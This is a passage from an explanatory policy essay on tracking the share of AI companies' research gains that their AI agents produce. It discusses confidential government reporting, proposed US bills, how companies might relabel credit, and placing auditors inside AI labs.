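AI's share of gains would fit well into this set. If the share rises while yearly efficiency gains stay the same and the number of researchers falls, AI is probably replacing people. If the share and the efficiency gains rise together while the company gives agents more of its computing power, feedback is a more likely explanation.

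Some of this information has started to appear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the fraction of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since that fraction can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The statement doesn't show whether the fraction ended at 5% or 50%, which would make a big difference to any estimate of the feedback.

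#### Who should see which metrics

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of the metrics: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, the use of computing power, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Companies would track most of the others themselves. Independent groups could estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking tools for companies.

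Governments might receive the confidential metrics only as combined figures for the whole industry. This would protect individual companies but weaken the warning. If AI's share is 10% at four companies and 60% at a fifth, the average is 20%, which hides the company that matters most. Governments should see each company's figure even if the public sees only the average.

### What companies would have to report

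Current laws require little of this reporting. In their later paper, Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. They propose standard reports to governments and auditors on, among other things, efficiency improvements, how companies divide their research spending, and "the fraction of research contributions produced by AI systems".

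The fraction of contributions produced by AI is very close to AI's share of gains, but a law would have to define it much more precisely. In the register with five entries, AI working without a human partner found 40% of the changes, but those changes made up only 4% of the log gain. A company could truthfully report either figure as the fraction produced by AI.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's many authors. Mandatory reporting therefore has support inside the companies that would have to do it, though co-writing a paper doesn't commit an author's employer to anything.

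In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This wait would give evaluators time to read a register before the next round of the feedback loop.

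In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

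Evaluators inside a company could check a share of gains far more easily than officials who only see a model before its release. The company may have used the model for research for months by then, and officials may never see a model it doesn't intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and in the earlier example the government had only 14 months from when the share was 17% to when the pace doubled.

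### Relabelled credit

A company could change its reported share without changing its research. It could lower the share by having an engineer enter a one-line version of an agent's idea in the register as a human proposal, or raise it by having agents write up suggestions that its researchers had already made in a meeting.

Companies have reasons both to overstate the share and to understate it. A high share suggests to investors that a company's agents are very capable, but it may also bring stricter regulation. GovAI's proposal describes a similar conflict for tests that compare AI with people. The results could undermine the marketing of AI agents if teams of people and AI do much better than AI alone, or raise public fears about unemployment or loss of control if AI does better alone.

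One defence is to require two figures, a lower one that counts only changes AI found alone and a higher one that counts every change in which AI took a substantial part. In the five-entry register, these are 4% and 68%. Suppose agents had found the new architecture by themselves, but the company falsely listed it as joint work. It would report a lower figure of 4% when the true one was 46%, but the higher figure would still be 68%. To hide the agents' part completely, the company would have to claim that they weren't involved, and their logs would contradict that claim.

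The range is wide, but a government would mainly watch how both figures change from one quarter to the next. Tracking changes also helps with the problem of comparing companies, which is difficult even when they all report honestly. A company with badly optimised code can find large gains quickly, as Klarna did with AlphaEvolve, while Google has to work much harder for a 1% gain. Companies also adopt published methods without knowing how much AI contributed to them. A rise from 10% to 30% at one company, under fixed rules, is therefore better evidence than a gap between one company at 10% and another at 30%.

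### Trade secrets and evaluators

A company has good reason to keep the entries in its register secret, because competitors could use them to make their own models cheaper. Anthropic gave METR much the same reason for its redactions. Publishing the share would reveal much less. If a competitor learned that agents found 30% of Anthropic's gains, it might spend more on agents, but it wouldn't learn what they had found.

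The public cannot check a percentage without its register. METR acknowledged this problem with its own assessment, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand to see the full version. That would at least let elected officials compare the evidence with the published conclusion.

Confidential sharing with evaluators already works to some extent. For its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's research abilities. METR also had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

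An evaluator who depends on what the company hands over can check the entries in a register but may never learn that others are missing. During the longer assessment in the autumn, Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR said it got more access than it expected. Legal powers or a presence on site would help an evaluator find missing entries.

The later paper by Chan and colleagues suggests placing auditors inside certain AI companies, and compares them to the staff of the US agencies that supervise nuclear power and national banks. An auditor present when a company adopted a change could ask the people involved where the idea came from while they still remembered. The auditor could also pick changes from the company's code and check whether they were in the register. The government would receive the two figures and the auditor's opinion of them, while the descriptions of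 the changes would stay with the company.
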